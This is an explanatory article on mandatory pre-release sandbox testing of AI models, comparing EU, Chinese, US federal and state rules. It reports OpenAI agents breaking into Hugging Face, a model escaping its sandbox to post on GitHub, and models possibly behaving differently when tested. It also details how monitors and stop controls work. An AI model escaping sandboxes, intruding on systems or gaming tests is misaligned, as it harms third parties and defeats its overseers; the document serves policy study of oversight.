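# Should AI developers be required to test models in sandboxes before release?

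## What sandbox testing, staged release and output monitoring are

Sandbox testing, staged release and output monitoring are ways for an AI developer to find out what a model does before it can do much harm. In sandbox testing, the developer runs the model in an isolated computing environment, where staff can watch it act and restrict its access to anything outside. In a staged release, the developer gives the model to successively larger groups of users and decides at each step whether to continue, stop or withdraw it. In output monitoring, software or people review what the model produces and does while it is in use. The debate is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

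The large developers already do some sandbox testing, staged release and output monitoring. Whether the law should require these practices became a pressing question in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

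Suppose a company has just trained a model that writes software. The model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to turn text into more text. To make it into a coding agent, the company's engineers add scaffolding, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as additional software that allows a model to plan ahead, pursue goals and interact with the world. In this case, the scaffolding lets the model open files, run commands and install packages. With a command line, the model can delete a database, which it could not do if it could only answer in text, so the company has to test the model and scaffolding together.

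The agent then goes through five steps: sandbox tests, use by the company's own staff, use by trusted outsiders, use by a small share of customers, and general release. Real companies divide the process slightly differently. Google's sequence, which *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reproduces, may run from internal testing to trusted outside testers and then to "a small portion of our user base". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

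### Inside the sandbox

The term "sandbox" comes from computer security, where it means an environment that restricts what an untrusted program may touch. AI researchers also use it for simulators, virtual copies of machines and supervised trials. In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) complain that using one name for such different set-ups gives reviewers little basis for judging the resulting evidence. They define a sandbox as a controlled and instrumented environment for testing an AI system under bounded risk, with explicit means of isolating the system, watching it, intervening and keeping evidence.

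| Part | What it covers | For the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| System under test (U) | Exactly what the testers are evaluating | One fixed version of the model with its scaffolding |
| Environment (E) | The world around the system, real or imitated | A copy of a company's code, a mock bug tracker, a local store of software packages |
| Boundary (B) | What separates that world from everything else | A virtual machine with no route to the internet, and passwords that work nowhere else |
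| Controllable inputs (C) | What the testers can vary | The tasks, plus traps such as a real-looking password left in a file |
| Monitors (M) | What observes and measures the run | A log of every command, file change and attempted connection, and software that flags suspicious ones |
| Interventions (I) | Means of stopping or changing the run | Pausing the agent, cancelling its passwords, shutting down the virtual machine |
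| Records (A) | Evidence for later review | The full transcript, the model version, the task list, the decisions staff took |
| Residual risk (R) | What the controls leave open | Unknown flaws in the virtual machine, tasks longer than any in the test, real customers' accounts |

According to OpenAI's recent accounts of its own systems, it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. A sandbox restricts the model's privileges, a virtual machine separates the work from the underlying computer, and network and cloud perimeters cut off the whole cluster.

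The monitors work in layers. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If a critical security boundary is at stake, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing power that the monitored activity uses.

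A stop command can halt a research workload's further output within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's safety measures. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company has also recommended keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, so that nobody can edit them afterwards.

An isolated environment becomes an experiment when testers record what the agent does and account for the risk that remains. If an agent finishes a hundred tasks without using a planted password, but the log doesn't show whether it opened the file containing the password, testers can't tell whether it left the password alone or never found it. Even with a perfect log, the result only covers an agent with fake passwords, and Singh and colleagues hold that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest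 evidence it depends on.

During sandbox testing, the company can undo nearly everything, because staff can delete the virtual machine, retrain the model and start again. But they cannot recall anything that has already left the sandbox. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during one internal evaluation, an OpenAI model got around its sandbox and posted its work on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Staff closed the post quickly, but several outsiders had already seen the method and used it.

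Unlike a technical sandbox, a regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement under which a firm tries out a product under a regulator's supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has one, and the EU AI Act provides for others. Regulators can learn a good deal from the paperwork (approvals, plans, exit reports), but Singh and colleagues warn against mistaking participation for technical validation. A firm could complete the programme without anyone checking what its agent does with a password it finds. A developer could also run a very strict technical sandbox without any regulator knowing about it. The debate over compulsory testing is about technical sandboxes.

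### From employees to everyone

Once the agent has passed its sandbox tests, the company's own engineers start using it for real work, a stage called internal deployment. The agent's access abruptly expands. IT之家 reports that OpenAI staff may give models at this stage access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure.

OpenAI (2026) described in May how its staff run Codex, its coding agent. Cutting off all of the agent's access would defeat the purpose, so the company sets rules for particular actions. Configuration files set which folders the agent may write to. Network rules allow expected destinations, block some others and require approval for unfamiliar ones. A second AI agent can approve low-risk requests so that engineers don't have to keep stopping. Logs record the prompts, approvals and results. When security software raises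 an alert, a triage agent reads those logs and passes its analysis to the security team.

The company can still withdraw the agent at once and restore damaged code from backups, but it can't undo a leak of secrets. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that internal uses face limited external oversight. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) observes that companies and researchers generally use "internal deployment" to mean more than the Act's definition of a "deployer" covers. A duty to test "before release" could therefore leave out internal deployment altogether, even though the agent may already have access to more valuable systems than most customers will ever give it.

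The next stage is release to trusted outsiders. A few partner firms might try the agent on their own code by connecting to the developer's servers. Specialist evaluators need much more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups that will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, namely Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that, depending on the assessment, they may get source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and may talk with the engineers responsible. Apollo, for instance, will look into whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the existing safeguards would detect it. The hypothetical company can end outsiders' access immediately, but it cannot repair whatever the agent has already broken on a partner's systems.

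Then the company opens the agent to, say, 1% of its customers. The model now runs on production infrastructure, the live servers, networks and accounts through which it serves real users, while the commands it issues run on the customers' own machines. The agent again comes with a sandbox, now meant to protect the customer's files and network during ordinary work. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a documentation page for Codex, describes three common settings. In read-only mode, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, the usual one for local work, it can edit files and run routine commands inside a working area. The third mode removes the file and network limits.

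*Codex サンドボックスの内部* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of the same product, also describes these limits as managed by the user. The developer has therefore given up control of the boundary. A customer can switch it off, and the company's tests with the boundary on do not establish what the agent will do without it. The developer's monitors cover what passes through its servers, and it depends on the customer for the rest. If something goes wrong, the company can return the whole group to the previous version, but the customer must deal with any files the agent has deleted from a laptop.

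General release increases the number and variety of the agent's users, even if the agent stays the same. A failure that happens once in 100,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of appearing in a trial of 1,000 sessions, but at a million sessions a day it happens about ten times daily. The company can still withdraw the agent, but doing so now also harms other firms that have built products on it.

### Hosted release and open weights

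The last three steps assume a hosted release, in which users reach the model through servers that the developer or a cloud provider controls. The company could instead publish the weights, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. It can still run sandbox tests and use the model internally before publishing. After publication, it cannot limit the model to a small share of customers, because anyone who downloads the weights can pass them on. Outputs are monitored only if whoever runs the model sets up monitoring.

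Developers also cannot withdraw a model once they have published its weights. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the nonprofit coalition Partnership on AI, warns that the original developers will "in effect be unable to decommission" systems that others build on the weights. For monitoring specialised open models, it suggests only that developers consider following what users report in public, for example on GitHub. A cloud company can host an open-weight model and monitor the customers who use it there, but anyone it turns away can run the model elsewhere. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to rely mostly on testing before publication, while those who host their models can spread safety checks over several steps.

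### Five choices inside a requirement

Legislators who want to require testing before release would have to specify which models the law covers. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is easy to check in advance, but computing power is a rough proxy for danger. A threshold based on capability is more directly tied to the danger, but somebody has to test a model to learn whether it meets the threshold for required testing. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in areas such as biology or cybersecurity must have safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability must also have them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected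 systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also uses the other approach in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which depends on the compute thresholds in law.

A common way to test a model is to send it harmful requests and count how often it refuses. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports on a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations. This objection is stronger for a coding agent, because what matters is what it does over several hours with a command line. A statute that lists particular tests will probably become outdated, while one that requires "adequate" tests lets the developer decide what is adequate unless a standards body specifies it.

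The tests can be run by the developer, outside assessors, or a government body such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Kumari notes that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a path from in-house to independent testing under the name "release gate regulation". Companies would begin by sharing the results of their own tests, independent bodies would in time carry out tests, and regulators could eventually decide whether to authorise deployment. Independent testers would need access to the model and perhaps to its weights, and sharing the weights would create one more place from which they could be stolen.

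If the coding agent can work on one task for two weeks, a one-week test can't cover a complete run. OpenAI makes the related point that an evaluation should reflect the length of the tasks a model carries out in real use. But each extra week of testing delays the product, and if there is no deadline, a slow regulator could block a release without ever refusing it.

Testing laws could also differ in what happens when a model fails. The proposal for release gates would let regulators order more tests, more safeguards or further training. A stricter law could let them forbid the release, a decision OpenAI made itself when it held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. A milder law could require only that the developer publish the result. A duty to test and publish is far lighter than a duty to obtain permission, though both are called mandatory testing.

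People who have considered these choices tend to favor one of three approaches. Some would have the law require tests before release and give a public authority the power to act on the results. Others would rely on voluntary tests and gradual release, with developers free to change their methods as they learn. A third group would let developers publish their models openly without having to pass any check first.

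## What developers must already do before release

As of December 2026, the EU and China require developers to test some models, while the US federal government asks them to test voluntarily. None of the three makes testing in a technical sandbox a condition of release. US state laws mostly require developers to disclose what testing they have done. But in June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide, so testing laws alone don't determine what a developer can release without permission.

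### The European Union

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries such risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

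Article 55 sets no deadline for the evaluation. Recital 114, in the Act's preamble, calls for evaluations, particularly before a model first goes on the market, but a recital can only help courts interpret a duty, not create one.

Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, a company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a Safety and Security Model Report before placing a model on the market. The report describes the evaluations and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company must give the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. If it is acting in good faith and sends an interim version on time, it can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office may therefore still be reading about the tests after the public has started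 using the model.

The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. It lists both staged access and monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, but only as examples of safeguards a company might choose.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 applies whether or not a company signs. Companies that don't sign must show by other adequate means that they comply. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign.

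The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself if the documents leave compliance in doubt or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission decides whether to use these powers, and a developer that has done its evaluations can release its model without anyone's permission.

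The duties mostly apply to models on the market, so they cover internal deployment weakly. Recital 97 makes an exception for a provider's own model if it is used only for internal processes, isn't essential to a product or service for others, and doesn't affect people's rights. A coding agent that works for months on its maker's own servers could plausibly fall within that exception until the company starts selling it.

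Article 57 of the Act requires each member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, alone or with other states. A firm that joins agrees a plan with the national authority, which can suspend the trial if it finds a serious risk that the firm can't reduce. A firm that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines under the Act, but remains liable for any damage it causes. Participation is voluntary, so a frontier developer can release a model in Europe without entering a sandbox.

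### China

China's duty is older and mostly concerns a different kind of harm. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have been in force since August 2023. Article 17 requires a provider whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. This wording is broad enough to cover most public chatbots. The Measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

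TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, explains how to do the assessment (China issued a national standard on the same subject in 2025). The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Reviewers then test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. In a separate check, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second limit prevents a model from passing by refusing everything. The provider can run the assessment itself or hire someone else.

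Much of the list is about what a model writes, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". It is therefore a poor test of the coding agent described earlier, which could refuse to answer every forbidden question and still delete a customer's database.

However, China goes further than the EU in one respect. Providers in practice complete the filing before launch, so the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can hold a service back by not accepting its filing. After launch, the authorities can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service.

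### The US executive order

The US has no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that members of Congress were still drafting and revising bills on frontier models at the start of December.

Federal testing has developed through voluntary agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after public release. By June 2026 CAISI was also working voluntarily with Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

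On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not reach the threshold.

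The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the date on which the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", according to the Federal Register text. News reports usually describe this period as the 30 days before public release, but in a staged release, trusted partners receive the model before the public does, possibly long before. The framework also lets the government help the developer choose those partners.

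Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But Section 5 preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used some of that authority against Anthropic.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had just launched two models, Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with additional safeguards for public use. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, before any foreign person could use either model. As News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) explains, the requirement applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad.

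The letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans. But the company couldn't reliably separate American users from foreign ones at that scale, so it disabled both models for everyone, S&P Global (2026) reported.

The government said it was worried about a possible jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) cites a CNN report that Amazon had found it. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was.

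According to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the Commerce Department's letter cited 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1) as its legal basis. This section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies. Lawyers call such a document an "is-informed" letter because it privately informs one company that it needs a licence.

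Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters don't necessarily go through the interagency process used for licences, and that this one had not. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department.

The statute may not apply this broadly. A foreigner who types a question into a model on an American server doesn't receive a copy of the model, but the government's theory treats access to the model's abilities as similar to handing over controlled technical knowledge. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* notes that whether existing law supports this "remains subject to debate". Anthropic negotiated an end to the suspension, which left the legal question open.

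Commerce first allowed Mythos 5 to go only to approved American organisations and government agencies. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, though only a vetted group regained Mythos 5. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Neither side described any technical change that led to the approval, so other developers could not learn from the episode what tests their own models would have to pass.

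### Whether later releases have needed approval

In the Transformer newsletter article *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) remark in passing that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. This claim is hard to reconcile with an order that expressly disclaims licensing.

The order is the better guide to the law. The disclaimer still stands, and an administration official told CNBC in July that the White House does not give approvals for private companies' releases. A developer that released a new model tomorrow without telling the government would not break any federal rule that requires permission to release.

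The government's practice looks more like what Hashim and colleagues describe. In late June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request, but cautioned that such oversight should not become the long-term default. The same CNBC report, republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had begun to decide which companies got access to the latest models, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves.

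Officials have also been open about the alternative to cooperating. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that BIS had "tools at our disposal" against a developer that ignored the route in the June order, and that the industry was now aware of it. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*

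It is harder to establish whether any particular release since June has depended on official approval. The administration finished its voluntary framework by the beginning of August and kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review, or even say whether one had taken place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and called the process "productive". But his remark doesn't show that OpenAI would have had to hold Astra back if the reviewers had objected.

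In October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had tested them, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relays a Politico story, quotes a senior official describing prior US review as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The official was talking about the order in which governments see a model, so the quotation doesn't settle whether developers must submit models for testing before release. UK AISI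 did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, though it tested Astra before release. Britain relies on voluntary access, so UK AISI had no legal right to insist on access.

None of these accounts describes a developer that held back a later model until it had formal approval, or one that went ahead against the government's wishes, so it is difficult to say how voluntary the reviews are. Hashim and colleagues' remark therefore seems fair as a description of the government's leverage but wrong as a statement of what the law requires.

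A developer that has submitted a model and heard nothing may currently release it, whereas a licensing law would require the developer to wait. But by releasing the model, it risks receiving a letter like the one sent to Anthropic. It also cannot look up the standard it is supposed to meet, and Cato complains that the executive doesn't have to publish its reasons for imposing a sanction.

### The White House accord and the auditor deadline

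In September the administration turned to an approach that Trump has encouraged and that AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) calls "self-policing". On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.

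Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes a safety accord with four layers. Each company sets up internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, including for attempts to hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator also checks them, and an independent committee of the board receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although according to its text, turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

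The signatories didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The accord as written would allow one company's auditor to run its own attacks on a model and another's to spend most of its time reading logs and interviewing staff.

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on 4 October, and its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 3 December, the group met the companies that signed the accord and set dates for the next steps. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee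 review compliance by then, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

None of these dates depends on when a model comes out. Hashim and colleagues call the first a deadline for "frontier developers" to hire auditors, but it applies only to companies that signed the accord, and missing it carries no legal penalty because the accord is voluntary. Hiring an auditor by December 31 also doesn't commit a company to finishing an audit before its next release.

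### The states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments, the results and any role outside evaluators played.

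SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). The law doesn't prescribe a test, and no state official approves the release.

But SB 53 goes slightly beyond disclosure, because it also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a developer commits in its framework to a month of sandbox tests before each launch and then skips them, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer can avoid that penalty by committing to less testing from the start. It may also revise its framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

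SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's original 2025 version would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to relies on published frameworks instead, as California's law does. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets a higher maximum penalty than California's, at $3 million for repeat violations.

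Of the three states' laws, only Illinois' SB 315 requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal: Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes them as annual compliance audits beginning in 2028. A compliance auditor checks whether the company did what it was supposed to do, so a company whose own tests were weak could pass if it carried them out faithfully.

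California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that private bodies certify models and that developers who chose to take part get some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, another California bill, proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. As introduced, neither bill would have required developers to test a model before releasing it.

The table compares these regimes. The audits listed for the White House accord and Illinois check a company's controls or compliance, and an auditor could complete one without testing the model itself.

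| Regime | Who tests | Before release? | Can anyone block release? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The developer, plus outside evaluators in most cases under the Code; the Commission may also test | Yes under the Code; Article 55 itself sets no date | No prior approval, but the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
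| China, Interim Measures | The provider or a firm it hires | Yes, in practice | Yes, the regulator can decline the filing | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |
| UK | UK AISI, if the developer gives it access | Often | No | None |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Federal agencies, if the developer volunteers | Yes, for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Not under the order | None |
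| US export controls, as used on Fable 5 | CAISI, according to Kessler's testimony | No, the letter came after launch | Commerce can require a licence for foreign users | Civil fines; for wilful violations, up to $1 million and 20 years in prison |
| White House accord | The developer, with an outside auditor checking its controls | No fixed time | No | None |
| California SB 53 | The developer, by methods it chooses | It must publish its results by the time of release | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
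| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer, by methods it chooses | As in California | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The developer, with a yearly outside audit of compliance | The audit is annual and not tied to a release | No | Civil penalties |

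## The case for requiring tests by law

Under current laws in the United States, a developer can choose its own tests, decide whether its model has passed, and release it. Supporters of compulsory testing think this is unsafe because people outside the company suffer much of the harm, competing developers have a reason to cut testing short, and a company shouldn't judge its own product.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a senator in 2023 that his most urgent suggestion on AI policy was testing before release, he recalls in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory tests at the Department of Energy for developers above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Neither effort produced a law, but members of Congress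 had made at least four more proposals by early December 2026.

### Why a developer might test too little

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim was a company that had no part in the test. Economists call harm to people outside the decision that caused it an externality. Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $30 million in delayed sales and prevent, on average, $100 million of damage. If the developer would bear only $10 million of that damage, it saves money by skipping the month, but society ends up $70 million worse off.

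Courts could narrow this gap by making developers pay for the harm their models cause. But compensation comes after the harm, and a company can't pay out more than it owns. A developer worth $10 billion would lose the same amount in a $100 billion accident as in a $10 billion one, so liability gives it no extra financial reason to prevent the larger accident.

A month of testing costs a company more when it has competitors. If a rival releases first, the company loses customers as well as a month's sales, so it may hurry even if both companies would prefer to be careful. A law that requires the same month of testing from both removes that disadvantage, at least between companies it covers. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that the companies racing to ship products and satisfy investors also decide whether their systems are safe.

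Companies do not always give in to competitive pressure to release a model. Anthropic withheld Mythos for a time because of its hacking abilities, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Hatheway replies that in these cases the public was relying on a few executives who could have decided otherwise.

Even a company with no competitors would have trouble judging its own model fairly. Its staff have spent months on the product, and the managers who receive the test results have promised investors a launch. "No industry gets to police itself," says Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

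*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) says that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. This is mostly right. UK AISI and CAISI also test models, but UK AISI depends on developers for access.

Deciding who should do the judging is harder. According to Hatheway, private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. A law can require independent tests immediately, but training the testers may take years.

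Testers also need someone to act on what they find. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, has warned that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). She cites the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. This is a reason to give somebody the power to stop a release, and most supporters cite the regulation of drugs and aircraft as a precedent for that power.

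### Drugs and aircraft

Marcus wants tests of widely used models to be mandatory, transparent and independent, perhaps modelled on those of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which weighs a new medicine's risks against its benefits. Quartz reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar comparison in a June 2026 essay, likening AI to cars, aviation and pharmaceuticals, useful technologies that could cause mass harm and that governments therefore regulate.

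A late-stage drug trial typically assigns patients at random to receive either the drug or a comparison, which is a placebo or an existing treatment. The researchers choose in advance what to count, such as deaths within a year. The trial tests the same pill that pharmacies later sell, and the researchers can estimate how much it changes that number in the kind of patient who will take it, and how uncertain the estimate is.

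A model test usually measures harm less directly than a drug trial does. Testers can count how many hacking tasks a model completes, but they can't tell from this how many break-ins will follow its release, which depends on who uses the model, what defences they meet and what they could have done without it. Developers can also add tools to a model after it is approved, letting it do things nobody tested. And unlike a drug, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A reader commenting on Marcus's article raised the example of Volkswagen, whose cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them.

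Drug trials also resemble sandbox tests less than the comparison suggests. A drug company tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then on a few dozen people, then on hundreds and often thousands. The later stages resemble a staged release that a regulator can halt. Someone who takes the FDA as a model should therefore want the law to govern the staged release too, not just a single test before it.

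To certify a large passenger aircraft, American rules require its structure to bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. They also require any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers calculate this probability from the known failure rates of parts instead of flying a billion hours to measure it. For example, if two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

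Nobody can do this calculation for a language model, because it has no parts with known failure rates. Adding a second copy to check the first may not help much, since both could make the same mistake. Testers have to run the model and count failures instead. If a coding agent completes 10,000 sandbox runs without a serious failure, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about one in 3,300, provided the runs resemble real use. They would need about three billion clean runs to show a rate below one in a billion.

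Drug and aircraft manufacturers take part in testing their own products, but regulators can see the evidence and refuse approval. Drug companies usually run and pay for their own trials, and the FDA examines the data. The US aviation regulator delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees. It did so with the Boeing 737 MAX, which it certified in 2017 and grounded in 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people.

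Supporters can use the history of drug regulation to answer critics who conclude that model testing is too immature for a similar law. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people, Congress first required companies to show that drugs were safe before selling them. It didn't require well-controlled trials of whether drugs worked until 1962. Regulators could refuse drugs in the meantime, which probably gave companies a reason to develop better evidence.

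The comparisons give decent support to having a regulator that can refuse approval, but very little to the idea that a model which passes would be as safe as an approved drug or a certified aircraft. A law that let developers advertise their approval could mislead people into believing that it was.

### What Anthropic has proposed

Anthropic would itself have to obey such a law. The framework it published in June 2026 would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold as in the EU, if the developer also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The financial test would exempt small companies, including any that train a dangerous model cheaply.

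Quartz reports that the framework covers four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and the use of AI to speed up AI development. The government could block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk. Developers would have to protect their model weights, and penalties would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

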